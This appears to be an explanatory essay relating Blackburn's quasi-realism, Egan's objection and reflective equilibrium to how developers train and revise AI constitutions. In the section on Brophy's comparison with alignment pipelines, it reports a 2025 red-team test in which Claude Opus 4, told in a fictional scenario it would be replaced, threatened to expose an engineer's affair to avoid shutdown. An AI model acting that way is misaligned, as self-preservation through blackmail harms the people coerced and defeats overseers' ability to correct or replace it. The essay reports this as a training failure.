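# Can AI training improve a model's moral sensibility? Self-critique, consistency training and simulated perspectives

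## What quasi-realists mean by a better moral sensibility

Expressivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval or condemnation, rather than describe a special kind of fact. Quasi-realism, a programme begun by the British philosopher Simon Blackburn, starts from expressivism and aims to explain why people may still speak of moral truth, error and improvement. Both belong to metaethics, which asks what moral judgments are, not which ones to accept. They bear on artificial intelligence because developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, by methods that resemble the improvements quasi-realists describe. A model criticises and rewrites its own answer, learns to answer a question the same way however the user words it, or works through a situation as an affected person would see it. Whether such training makes a model's moral responses better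 depends partly on what "better" can mean if those responses cannot be judged against independent moral facts.

### Attitudes that behave like beliefs

Suppose that Jane sees two youths hurting a cat and thinks that they ought not to. A moral realist holds that Jane has noticed the act's wrongness as well as the youths, the cat and the howling. An expressivist holds that she has noticed the youths, the cat and the pain, and has responded with condemnation, which the sentence "that is wrong" expresses. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism*, where it illustrates projectivism, a companion doctrine on which Jane's feeling affects her experience so that the wrongness seems to lie in the act itself. Blackburn holds both expressivism and projectivism, but projectivism is only an account of what causes moral experience, so someone could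 accept it and still hold that Jane ends up with an ordinary belief, perhaps a false one.

Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer said that moral sentences are neither true nor false, but ordinary speakers call moral claims true and false all the time. In 1977 J. L. Mackie concluded that ordinary moral talk rests on a mistake, because it presupposes moral facts and there are none. In *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), Blackburn recalled being dissatisfied with that conclusion. He sympathised with the older expressivists, but he thought ordinary moral language was in perfect order and that the philosophers had made the mistake by demanding some special fact for it to report.

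To defend that position, Blackburn had to answer an argument from Peter Geach. Someone may reason that lying is wrong, that if lying is wrong then getting your little brother to lie is wrong, and that getting your little brother to lie is therefore wrong. The reasoning is valid. Yet a person who says "if lying is wrong" is not condemning lying, and "if boo to lying" is not grammatical. Wright (1985), reviewing *Spreading the Word* (1984), the book in which Blackburn set out his programme, points out that an expressivist with no reply could go on using moral language only by avoiding inferences of this kind. In *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist, Blackburn replies that attitudes come in sets, and that people use "if" to explore whether a whole set is defensible. A speaker who asserts the conditional about the little brother is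 in effect criticising anyone who opposes lying but tolerates getting a little brother to lie.

That explains the grammar, but it does not yet show that one moral attitude can be better than another. Without that, talk of moral truth would mean very little. As McDowell (1988) remarks in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, people also express attitudes to flavours of ice cream, and nobody thinks there is much truth in those. McDowell is a critic of Blackburn, but he clearly explains what the quasi-realist adds, which is that moral attitudes come from sensibilities, and people argue about the merits of those sensibilities.

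### The parts of a sensibility

McDowell defines a sensibility as a propensity to form various attitudes in response to various features of situations. It is a standing disposition, such as a readiness to pity people in trouble, rather than a single outburst of pity. People approve and disapprove of sensibilities as they do of actions, and they give reasons for these judgments. For example, they call a neighbour callous or a judge fair-minded.

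Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998) compares a person's ethical sensibility to a device whose input is a representation of a situation, an action or a character, and whose output is an attitude that favours some policies and choices over others. In *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, Ross and Turner (2005) describe the inputs more precisely as states, such as beliefs and perceptions, that represent how a person takes the world to be and tend to disappear when the person meets evidence against them. The outputs represent how the person would like the world to be, and tend to persist despite evidence that the world is otherwise.

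Ross and Turner work through an example of Blackburn's, in which a bully teases Jimmy, a shy newcomer to a boarding school. The input is that Jimmy is easily frightened and hesitates to respond to aggression, and the output is the judgment that teasing him is wrong. An observer gets from one to the other through more general goals, such as ending the teasing of shy people or ending suffering. A bully who shares those goals but lets other motives override them needs, in Ross and Turner's words, "a good talking to", while one who lacks the goals needs something closer to an education.

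Blackburn thinks it is important to keep description and attitude separate, so that a critic can ask whether a situation, described in neutral terms, deserves the response it gets. McDowell holds that the two can fuse in a single state, a trained way of seeing. Blackburn objects that a bully could then claim he simply sees that teasing Jimmy is fine, and dismiss his critics as blind. Ross and Turner broadly side with Blackburn on the nature of moral judgment, but they think this objection fails because, on both theories, culture forms a person's moral outlook and can reform it. Both theories therefore allow a sensibility to improve, but Blackburn's input-output picture has the advantage of distinguishing the places where a change might occur.

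Blackburn denies that the device works mechanically, like a conveyor belt, and compares the good person to a skilled sportsman who has learned which features of a ball's flight matter. Gauthier (2018), in *Values, Virtue, and the Ethical Sportsman*, argues that the comparison is incomplete. A sportsman already wants to win and usually has a coach, so it is clear what counts as a better stroke. Without a comparable standard, Gauthier argues, no moral response would be better than another. Blackburn does offer standards, but they are themselves things he approves of, and whether that is enough has been disputed ever since.

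### The improvement criteria

The best-known statement comes late in *Ruling Passions*, where Blackburn asks how an expressivist can make sense of the fear that his own moral opinions are mistaken. He replies that there are things he admires, "for instance, information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination, coherence". Other people sometimes fall short in these respects and form bad opinions as a result, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to rule this out in his own case. So when he worries that one of his opinions is wrong, he is worrying that it may be due to some such defect. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) and *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) both build on this passage. The words "for instance" leave the list open, and Blackburn does not define its items there.

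**Information.** Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that he firmly believed there ought to be a minimum wage, but that he knew little economics. If economists convinced him that a minimum wage would keep work from getting done, he would have to change his mind. The things he cares about could stay the same while his beliefs about the policy changed. By contrast, he could not imagine any discovery that would overturn his conviction that one should not be unkind to children, so he was willing to say that he knew it.

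**Sensitivity.** Two teachers watch the bully and Jimmy across a playground. One sees boys joking, while the other notices that Jimmy has stopped answering and keeps looking at the door. Only the second teacher responds to the part of the scene that matters, much as a good batsman picks up spin that a poor one misses.

**Maturity** is the hardest of the five to pin down. A natural reading is that it concerns proportion and steadiness. Suppose a nineteen-year-old student ends a friendship for good because the friend revealed one secret. At forty, the same person would be hurt, but would ask what had happened and might forgive the friend. The later response is better judged and depends less on mood, even if the person knows no more about the betrayal.

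**Imagination.** Even just representing a situation in a way that suggests a verdict can take "the most delicate exercise of observation and imagination", a phrase of Blackburn's that Gauthier quotes. A manager closing a branch office may know that forty people will lose their jobs, and know their ages and notice periods. If the manager then pictures one of them reading the news in an email on a Friday evening, the manager learns no new facts but may feel differently about sending it. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume call this capacity to picture another person's situation and be moved by it "sympathetic imagination", and treat it as a source of moral judgment in general.

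**Coherence.** In the *Dialogue*, Blackburn's quasi-realist describes a politician who thinks he must not lie but may break promises, and says that such a person has "a fracture in his attitudes".

Information and imagination mostly change the description that a sensibility takes as input. Sensitivity is about which parts of that description a person responds to, and maturity is about the response itself. Coherence is a relation among many responses and the beliefs that surround them, so it cannot appear in a single case.

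Gamester classes these criteria as higher-order norms rather than neutral measures, using an idea borrowed from Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, of norms that govern the acceptance of other norms. Someone who calls one outlook better than another because it is more imaginative is expressing approval of imaginative outlooks. An expressivist must therefore treat "a better sensibility" in the same way as "a wrong act". Whether a person has more information than she had last year is a fact about her psychology, but anyone who says the change has improved her moral outlook is making a further judgment.

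### Coherence and consistency

A consistent moral sensibility does not both condemn and permit the same act, and it judges like cases alike. Philosophers discuss the second requirement under the name of supervenience, the principle that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. McDowell treats consistency as only the formal part of the criticism of a sensibility.

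Wright sets out Blackburn's version of the requirement. Let D be a complete description of an action in non-moral terms. It need not be a necessary truth that every action fitting D is wrong. What is necessary is a conditional:

if some action fits D and is wrong, then every action that fits D is wrong.

Someone can decline to condemn a certain kind of theft without contradicting himself, but if he condemns one instance, he is committed to condemning any other that is exactly like it.

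Amusement is not subject to such a rule, so it is fair to ask why moral attitudes should be. As Wright observes, people may laugh at a joke once and not the second time, and nobody accuses them of inconsistency. Blackburn answers that people moralise in order to guide decisions, and verdicts that did not depend on the features of things could not guide any. He told Dall'Agnol that a person who moralised in that way would be "just a nuisance". Wright is unpersuaded, because a good comedian can plan an act around an audience's responses although the audience owes him no consistency. Practical planning therefore seems to require only that responses be fairly predictable. Both sides agree that morality demands more than that, but if Wright is correct, the expressivist still has to explain why.

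Consistency is also easy to achieve. A man who answered "permissible" to every moral question would never contradict himself. An official who rejected every applicant with a certain surname would also be consistent.

Coherence requires more than avoiding contradiction, because verdicts, principles and background beliefs should also support one another. Blackburn's politician, who condemns lying but not promise-breaking, need not contradict himself, since these are different acts. But the likeliest reason for condemning lies, that other people rely on what he tells them, counts just as much against breaking promises. He could come to condemn promise-breaking, as Blackburn would like, become more tolerant of lying, or look for a real difference between the two. The demand for coherence alone does not favour any of these repairs. The state in which such adjustments settle is usually called reflective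 equilibrium. Even perfect coherence would not be enough. Bex-Priestley discusses Gibbard's imaginary example of an ideally coherent Caligula whose sole aim is to make others suffer, and many philosophers accept that such a person is at least possible. Blackburn's list has four other items besides coherence, and Caligula could hardly score well on all of them.

### Neurath's boat

To explain what supports the criteria if they are themselves attitudes, Blackburn borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared human knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Blackburn says that when he investigates whether one of his opinions is due to a defect, he stands on one part of the ship and inspects the rest.

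A woman may suspect that her contempt for beggars comes from a failure of imagination. To find out, she relies on her admiration for imagination and her trust in what people who have lived on the street tell her. Another year, she may wonder whether she overrates vivid stories and neglects statistics. She then questions her regard for imagination while relying on her respect for information, so she never suspends all her attitudes at once.

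Gamester compares this structure with a hierarchy, in which second-order norms govern ordinary moral judgments, third-order norms govern the second, and so on. Either the series never ends or it stops at some highest norm that nothing governs. He finds that unattractive and prefers the boat, in which every norm answers to others. He also gives the process an exact form. Write x >_z y for "outlook x is better than outlook y by the lights of outlook z". An outlook x is then accessible from y in either of two cases:

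- x >_y y, so that x is better than y by y's own lights; or
- there is an outlook z such that z >_y y, and x is accessible from z.

In other words, a person can get from y to x by a series of steps that each count as an improvement by the standards she holds when she takes it. Her standards may change along the way. A judgment is stable for her if she holds it now and would still hold it in every outlook she could reach this way.

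McDowell argued in 1987 that criticising an ethical concept requires only other ethical concepts, and he took this to count against Blackburn. On his reading, a projectivist must rank sensibilities from outside, perhaps by appeal to the social order and co-operation that ethics helps to secure, before speaking of truth. He doubted that anyone could rank senses of humour this way, without using the idea of what is really funny. The boat passage, published eleven years later, makes Blackburn look much closer to McDowell on this point than McDowell's lecture suggests. They still disagree about what moral values are, but much less about how a person improves morally.

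### Truth as the limit of improvement

In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn tried out the idea that to call a moral judgment true is to say that it belongs to the set of attitudes we would have if we took every possible opportunity to improve them. The proposal needs no realm of moral facts, and it allows for error because anyone's present attitudes may differ from the fully improved ones.

Bex-Priestley illustrates the limit with a hall of hypothetical observers, in which those further north are better informed and those further east are more sensitive. Someone who doubts his own view of the 2003 invasion of Iraq looks to Irene, the observer whose qualities he most admires. But Irene may think she could do better too, and defer to Jon, who defers to Karen. The chain might end with an observer who would change nothing about her own position, or it might run in a circle. It might also go on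 for ever, in which case the most one can hope for is a point after which no further step overturns the verdict.

Two people could also improve at every step and still end up with opposed attitudes. There would then be no single best set of attitudes for a true judgment to belong to. Blackburn saw this difficulty in 1984. He replied that someone who recognises a rival outlook as equally admirable already has a reason to revise their own, so the divergence is a sign that they still have room to improve. The reply is ingenious, but it assumes that there is always a third position that both people would count as better.

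Blackburn had another reservation in the same book, which Wright's review brings out. He thought it should be generally acceptable to say that if a person forms beliefs only in the proper way, and ends up believing something, then it is true. But he thought such statements should never be trivial, because even the best methods of inquiry can fail. A theory that defines truth as whatever the best methods would deliver makes them trivial. He pressed this point against coherence theories of truth, and it also raises a difficulty for defining moral truth as membership of the best set of attitudes. He wrote that he did "not greatly commend the question" of whether moral commitments are true in the same sense as others or only in a different one.

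On his later, deflationary view, to call a claim true is just to assert it. Bex-Priestley explains that a speaker who says "stealing is wrong" voices disapproval of theft, and that adding "it is true that" or "it is a fact that" to the front of the sentence doesn't change that attitude. Even "stealing is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it" can express disapproval of stealing in all circumstances, including those in which people have come to like it. In the *Dialogue*, the quasi-realist discusses whether we must give a share of our income to charity. If we decide that we must, then we think it is true that we must. He recognises no further question of truth, though he adds that deciding the issue is the difficult part.

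Wright had already seen that if a quasi-realist can repeat everything a realist says, it becomes hard to state what the quasi-realist denies. Blackburn replied to Dall'Agnol that he can do without a weighty notion of truth but needs a weighty notion of representation. On his view, saying that there is a table in the room represents the world in a way that making a promise does not, and moral talk is more like the promise.

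Another limitation of the deflationary view matters more for the question of improvement. Gamester points out that the view lets a person who thinks eating meat is wrong call it a fact that eating meat is wrong, but gives her no way to understand the thought that she might be mistaken. The improvement criteria are no longer used to define truth, but they are still needed to explain that thought. To think that she might be mistaken is to think that she might change her mind if she were, say, better informed or more imaginative. The philosopher Andy Egan objected that this account leaves each person immune in her own eyes to a kind of error that others can suffer. In a 2009 reply, Blackburn distinguished what a person could recognise as an improvement from what is one. He also declined to say what moral error consists in because, he said, that is itself a moral question.

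### How training changes a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a base model only to predict text, most of it from websites and books. Given a moral question, a base model may continue with a thoughtful answer, an insult or more questions, since all of these follow such questions in its training data.

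Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples to change how it responds. Developers may supply questions with example answers for it to imitate. In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. In learning from AI feedback, a model compares the answers, often using a constitution, which is a written set of principles or description of character that developers want the trained model to follow. Much of the human influence then comes from how people word the constitution.

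A prompt is the text a model receives while in use, including any instructions a developer has placed before the user's message. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights. If a user asks for advice about an eviction and adds "consider how the tenant sees it", the answer may become more humane, but the next user, who does not add those words, gets the model's usual response. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so changes how the model tends to respond without such reminders. Since a sensibility is a standing disposition, fine-tuning is the more obvious way to change it, while changing the prompt is closer to changing the input. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a developer can attach the same instruction to every conversation.

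## The case that training can improve a model's moral sensibility

Optimists about moral training hold that a model's settled ways of responding to moral cases can get better or worse, that the qualities on Blackburn's list are reasonable tests of whether they have improved, and that developers already have tools for producing several of those qualities. This view does not require believing that a language model feels anything, or that anyone has found the correct moral theory.

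### A method for each criterion

Information is the easiest to match. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. For a question about the minimum wage, it could add economists' findings. Often, though, the model already has the relevant facts in its weights but doesn't use them in its answer. A model asked whether a man should stop his elderly father driving may reply at once with a remark about autonomy. Prompted reflection adds an instruction to list the relevant facts first, and the model may then bring up the father's eyesight, the lack of a bus and the danger to other people on the road.

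Both methods work through the prompt, so neither changes the model's lasting dispositions by itself. But a developer can collect the better answers and fine-tune the model to give them without the prompt.

Consistency training is meant to make a model's moral verdicts more coherent. Suppose a model reads ten wordings of a case in which a nurse lies to a patient, and condemns the lie in eight of them. The developer can use the majority verdict as a pseudo-label, a model's answer that replaces a human's as the training target, and train the model until it gives the same verdict for every wording. Some versions also reward the model when its verdicts on different cases are consistent with each other.

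Perspective simulation corresponds to imagination. For example, before advising a landlord about an eviction, the model describes the coming month as the tenant would see it. Self-critique, in which a model checks its own draft against written principles and rewrites it, corresponds to something Blackburn describes but leaves off his list, the way a sailor stands on one plank to inspect another.

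No training method specifically targets sensitivity or maturity. The closest is ordinary fine-tuning on good examples or on human preferences between answers, and it would be surprising if that improved neither. An optimist can admit this gap, because a model's moral sensibility has still improved if it becomes better informed, more coherent and more imaginative without losing as much elsewhere.

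### What "implement" could mean

Someone who says that a training method implements moral improvement might mean only that it resembles what people do when they improve. A stronger claim is that the method reliably causes changes that count as improvements by Blackburn's criteria. An even stronger claim is that improvement consists in carrying out the method.

Resembling the way people improve morally is neither sufficient nor necessary for a training method to improve a model. A model advising a landlord can write a moving page in the tenant's voice and then give exactly the advice it would have given anyway. Removing thousands of false crime statistics from the training data might make a model fairer to immigrants, although people don't become fairer that way.

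Blackburn's list names qualities rather than procedures, which fits badly with the claim that the training method is itself the improvement. A voter, for example, can become well informed by reading newspapers or by taking evening classes. The claim would also make it senseless to ask whether a round of consistency training had made a model worse, yet that is a sensible question. Imagination is a harder case, because being imaginative partly means picturing other people's situations, so the exercise looks like part of the quality. Even there, people admire a readiness to do it unasked. Training would have to produce that readiness, and doing the exercise once under instruction does not show it.

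So the optimist needs only the causal claim. Gamester's notation for comparing outlooks helps to state it. Let m stand for a model's moral dispositions before training, m′ for its dispositions afterwards, and j for the outlook of the person judging them. The claim is that

m′ >_j m

usually holds after this kind of training, that it holds because of the training, and that the difference shows on cases unlike the training examples. The standards here are the judge's, whereas Gamester used those of the person who changes. An aunt may see that her nephew has become more considerate before he has any opinion on the subject. As with any moral judgment, people with different outlooks may disagree about whether a model has improved.

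The claim that training can improve a model's moral sensibility is modest, but it requires evidence that the claim of resemblance doesn't require. A developer has to show that a change persists without the prompt and extends to unfamiliar cases, and then check whether training has damaged the other qualities.

### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

Even if each method works by itself, the results have to fit together. New information may undermine a principle, and a principle may conflict with a verdict that nobody wants to give up. The best-known account of how to deal with such conflicts comes from John Rawls, who introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

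Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes how reflective equilibrium works. A person starts with moral reactions and sets aside those formed in haste, under pressure, out of self-interest or through a mistake in reasoning. The remaining reactions are called "considered judgments". The person then looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, either may give way, depending on which the person is surer of. For instance, someone might start with the principle that whatever the majority wants is just. But a majority might want to suppress a religion, and most people who think about it are surer that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience than they are of the principle. Rawls accordingly gave basic liberties priority over the will of the majority.

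In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which is between moral judgments and principles alone, from wide reflective equilibrium, which also includes background theories about what people are like, how societies work and what makes a procedure fair. He required these theories to have support that is largely independent of the moral judgments they help to test. Suppose a hospital committee approves a treatment described as saving 200 of 600 patients and rejects one described as letting 400 of the 600 die. The outcomes are the same, and psychologists know that such descriptions can sway people. This gives the committee a reason to distrust its reactions that doesn't come from its moral principles. Independent checks like this are also the usual reply to critics who say that reflective equilibrium merely makes people's prejudices consistent.

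The procedure doesn't require moral facts to exist, so a quasi-realist can use it unchanged. It closely resembles Neurath's boat, since every judgment, principle and theory can be revised.

### Brophy's comparison with alignment pipelines

Brophy argues that developers have come close to the wide form without meaning to. In this comparison, the text a base model learns from corresponds to the initial reactions, since it contains a large number of contradictory moral opinions. Human-written example answers and human preferences filter these opinions into something like considered judgments. The dispositions the model acquires correspond to principles, and its constitution, other instructions and knowledge of the world correspond to background theories. Repeated rounds of answering, criticism and further training correspond to the back-and-forth adjustment.

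Brophy adds red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was told in a fictional scenario that it would be replaced, and it threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He considers this a failure of equilibrium, because the model's conduct under pressure did not fit the principles behind its training. Developers can use such failures to guide the next round, much as philosophers use counterexamples.

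Parts of the comparison are loose. Brophy treats the constitution as a set of moral principles in one place and as background theory in another. The difference matters because Daniels wanted background theories to provide an independent check, and a developer's statement of its values cannot provide one. Brophy more or less admits this when he says that, for the model, a constitution is a set of instructions rather than an independently verified theory. Psychology, social science and evidence about how AI affects people are much better candidates for background theory.

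Brophy also draws a stronger claim from the comparison than the optimist needs. He thinks a good process can help justify its results morally, so it is not enough for a model's answers to match human moral judgment. A model might improve even through a process that no philosopher would admire. But the process is still useful evidence about how a model will handle cases nobody has tested, and the blackmail scenario shows why good answers to ordinary questions are a poor guide to those cases.

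Reflective equilibrium involves revising both principles and verdicts to fit each other. Brophy concedes the largest gap, which is that developers who train a model with a constitution revise its verdicts to fit the principles but seldom revise the principles to fit its verdicts. A model may apply the fixed text flexibly, which he compares to the US Supreme Court reinterpreting the American constitution without amending it.

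In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the cautionary example of a model taught to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. Suppose a widow wants only to talk about her husband's favourite songs. If training only applies the rule to cases, the model learns to send her to a therapist. If cases can also change the rule, hers counts against it, and someone rewrites it. Brophy proposes software that would score conflicts among verdicts, principles and background theories, and people would review the constitution when conflicts persisted.

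### How far developers revise their constitutions

Since Brophy wrote in May 2025, developers have closed part of this gap, although not in quite the way he proposed.

The clearest case comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose Model Spec is its equivalent of a constitution. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI used disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

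Here people's judgments about cases did change the principles. The 80% figure probably makes the Model Spec look better than it is, because the model that applied it had already learned from human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to ask whether the new rules expressed what they meant. It also tried having a model draft the changes and keep those that brought its rankings closer to people's, but this method missed things that a researcher noticed, such as how much weight participants gave to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

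The internal review is the most interesting part from Daniels's point of view. Someone comparing four answers to one political question has little reason to think about what happens when millions of people receive persuasive answers. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. They were therefore using a view about society to check verdicts on single cases, as wide equilibrium requires. They also weighed product changes already under way, which have no obvious place in wide equilibrium.

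OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a policy of changing either the model's behaviour or the Model Spec when training accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with the document. Allowing both kinds of change is right, but the reason for each change matters too. A developer who rewrites a principle because a hard case has exposed a flaw in it is reflecting, while one who rewrites it because the model keeps breaking it may only be lowering the standard. Many revisions are made for other reasons. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of August 18, 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and removed guidance meant for older models.

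In January 2026, Anthropic made a more sweeping change, replacing a list of separate principles with a long document that gives reasons. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company believes models that understand the reasons will cope better with new situations. Joe Carlsmith, one of the document's two lead authors, said in a talk at Yale Law School that a developer can also reword a constitution and see how the model changes. As Carlsmith (2026) describes it, the model's responses can then be evidence against a particular wording, though a person still decides whether the responses or the wording should change.

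Anthropic also consults its models, several of which commented on drafts of the constitution and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Askell and colleagues want to know if a model comes to disagree with the document after reflection, and they hope to develop more formal ways of finding out. They hope the model will reach "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium", in which it examines its core values and endorses them. This is narrower than Daniels's idea, because success means that the model accepts values other people have written down, although they say its objections could lead them to change their approach. They also want the model not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident that its own ethical view is right, so it may voice disagreement but is limited in how it may act on it.

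Claude's endorsement of its constitution is weak evidence that the values in it are good. Claude models use the constitution to write conversations and rank answers that serve as training data, so approval is roughly what one would expect, and an objection would be much more informative.

The gap has therefore narrowed, particularly at OpenAI, but people still do the revising, mostly between versions of a document. The people affected also have little control over the revisions. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process that signals public consent, and that no independent body settles disputes over how to read them. This is a serious objection to the documents' authority, but a constitution could make a model more perceptive and humane even if nobody voted for it. Brophy himself says that the designers, not the model, do the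 real reflecting, but this matters little to whether training can improve the model, which can benefit from a better rule whoever revised it.

### The comparison with moral education

Carlsmith suggests that a constitution may be more like "a guide to raising the model" than a law for it to follow. The comparison helps answer the natural objection that adjusting billions of numbers until the right answers come out cannot morally improve a model.

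Much of a child's moral education is fairly mechanical as well. A three-year-old who grabs a toy hears "give it back" dozens of times before she understands why. Her father asks how she would feel if someone took hers, which prompts her to simulate another child's perspective. He reads her the same story about a lonely bear every night for a month. At first she says sorry because he makes her, and later because she feels sorry. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. If she grows up to be kind, people don't usually think her kindness is fake just because it began with repetition and scolding.

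Quasi-realists have a particular reason to agree, since Blackburn thinks an opinion is suspect because of a defect such as ignorance or insensitivity. An opinion that began in rote training is suspect if the training hid relevant facts, but not merely because the training was rote.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, takes a contrary view. Lu holds that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them after critical reflection. Adjusting to feedback does not count as reflection. If a military drone gets better at sparing medics during simulated training, Lu argues, it has only acquired a mechanism for earning more reward. Yet Lu also says that the test should be what a system can do, not how it does it, and offers as a model AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Professionals now study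 its moves, and Lu thinks it hard to deny that it had some insight into the game. But AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, as did its successors, which trained by playing against themselves, and wins and losses are also a form of reward. If reward can produce insight into Go, a moral disposition isn't necessarily empty because it came from reward. Lu's drone may still lack the capacity to reflect, but that would have to be shown from what it can do.

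Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, thinks that philosophers often try and fail to turn moral common sense into a set of rules, so that people who follow the rules do worse than if they had trusted their judgment. A boy who treats "never tell tales" as an absolute rule, for instance, may keep quiet when a friend is in danger. Carlsmith believes that language models have absorbed much of the same common sense from human writing, and that strict rules can make them respond less intelligently. If he is right, developers who want coherence should be careful about getting it by imposing a few simple principles.

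Indoctrination also uses repetition, correction and stories, so the comparison with raising a child cannot show that any particular training has improved a model. It does suggest what to look for in one. A well-brought-up teenager can handle situations her parents never mentioned, and eventually she tells them that one of their rules is unfair and explains why.

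## The case that no fixed procedure amounts to moral improvement

When a teenager tells her parents that one of their rules is unfair, they have to work out whether she has seen something they missed or just wants to stay out later. Knowing how they raised her doesn't settle that, so they have to think about the rule. A sceptic about moral training says this is true of any method of moral improvement. Saying that a method has made a sensibility better is a moral judgment about the result, and no method can make that judgment unnecessary. Much of the support for this position comes from Blackburn himself.

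### Doubts about the criteria

The improvement criteria are neutral measures only if more of each is always better, and in *Ruling Passions* Blackburn himself questions whether this is true of coherence. A father might believe that children should obey without question, but keep making exceptions because he can't bear to see his daughter cry. His outlook is incoherent, and he could make it coherent by learning not to care when she cries. In some experiments, consistency training amplified a model's existing fault, which suggests that this problem can arise in practice.

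Gibbard and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin have raised similar doubts about other criteria, and examples are easy to find. Courts often keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury, although the information is true, because jurors may give it too much weight. A surgeon who vividly pictured the patient's fear might operate less well. Someone who values imagination could reply that this is the wrong kind of imagination, or the wrong time for it. That may be correct, but it is a judgment about when imagination is good, and listing "imagination" as a criterion doesn't provide that judgment.

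Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, also denies that moral error must come from ignorance or some general failure of intellect. Some defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and some had money at stake. But others may have known everything relevant that their critics knew and been under no special influence. More information would not have helped such people, and their critics could say only that they had failed to see what they should have seen.

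Dworkin holds that any reason for giving up a conviction is another conviction. People who try to bring their opinions into equilibrium therefore assume the standards they hope to justify. He compares the structure to a geodesic dome, in which the struts hold one another up. Dworkin is a fierce critic of quasi-realism, but his view on this point differs little from the idea behind Neurath's boat.

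Suppose a developer writes a program that scores a model on all five criteria and keeps training it until the total stops rising. The developer has to choose a test for maturity, a way of trading imagination against coherence, and a point beyond which more information stops counting. Reasonable people would choose differently. A high total shows that the model meets the developer's standards, but not that those standards are good, and a second program written to check the first would need standards of its own.

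### Egan's objection

One possible reply is that moral error is just whatever improvement would remove. A judgment that survived every improvement would then have to be true, and a long enough process of improvement could certify its own results. Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this view of error has an unwelcome consequence for quasi-realists.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, explains the problem with a quarrel about boiled eggs. Anna, as we may call her, thinks it wrong to open an egg at the big end, and Ben thinks it perfectly all right. They agree on all the facts. Neither would change sides through any development that he or she would regard as an improvement. Egan calls a disagreement of this sort fundamental, and he calls a judgment stable if no change that the person would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. The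 argument then goes as follows:

1. For Anna to think that her judgment might be mistaken is for her to think that some improvement might lead her to give it up.
2. What she counts as an improvement depends on what she admires.
3. If her judgment is stable, nothing she counts as an improvement would lead her to give it up.
4. So if her judgment is stable, she cannot make sense of its being mistaken.
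5. Ben's judgment may be just as stable, but Anna can still call it mistaken, because in doing so she simply expresses her own disapproval of opening eggs at the big end.
6. Anna therefore has a guarantee against a kind of error to which Ben is exposed.

The guarantee implies that Anna can never be cut off from the moral truth, although Ben can, and she has it before she looks at any evidence about either of them. She still can't infer from it that she is right about eggs, since she may not know whether her judgment is stable. Egan used Blackburn's own phrase, "unpardonably smug", against him. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, adds that Ben can claim the same guarantee if he is a quasi-realist too, so the position looks incoherent as well as conceited.

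Anna could avoid the problem by saying that nobody's stable judgments are ever mistaken. But then she would have to say the same about Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who approves of torture and would still approve of it after every change he regarded as an improvement. Bex-Priestley sees two ways to do this, neither of them attractive. Anna can hope that even Caligula would eventually change his mind, or she can say that his judgment is true for him.

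### Blackburn's reply

In *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), Blackburn replies that Egan has run two principles together. Applied to Anna, they are:

- (M) If Anna's judgment would survive every change that she could recognise as an improvement, it is true.
- (I) If Anna's judgment would survive every change that is an improvement, it is true.

Egan's argument needs (M), but Blackburn accepts only (I). Anna may be too complacent to recognise some improvements as improvements. Her judgment could then survive every change she would welcome and still be false, just as Ben's could.

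Blackburn accepts (I) because replacing a false judgment with the truth is always an available improvement. This defends (I), but nobody could use it as a test without already knowing which changes are improvements. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor objects that this makes the account circular. It was supposed to explain what people do when they wonder whether they are wrong, but it now says they are wondering whether their judgment would survive a process that includes removing wrong judgments.

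The circularity is a weakness in an analysis of moral doubt, but it is the most important part of the reply for anyone hoping to automate moral improvement. With (M), a developer could in principle put a model through every change the model would recognise as an improvement and declare whichever moral beliefs survived to be true, whereas with (I) the developer has to judge whether the changes are improvements.

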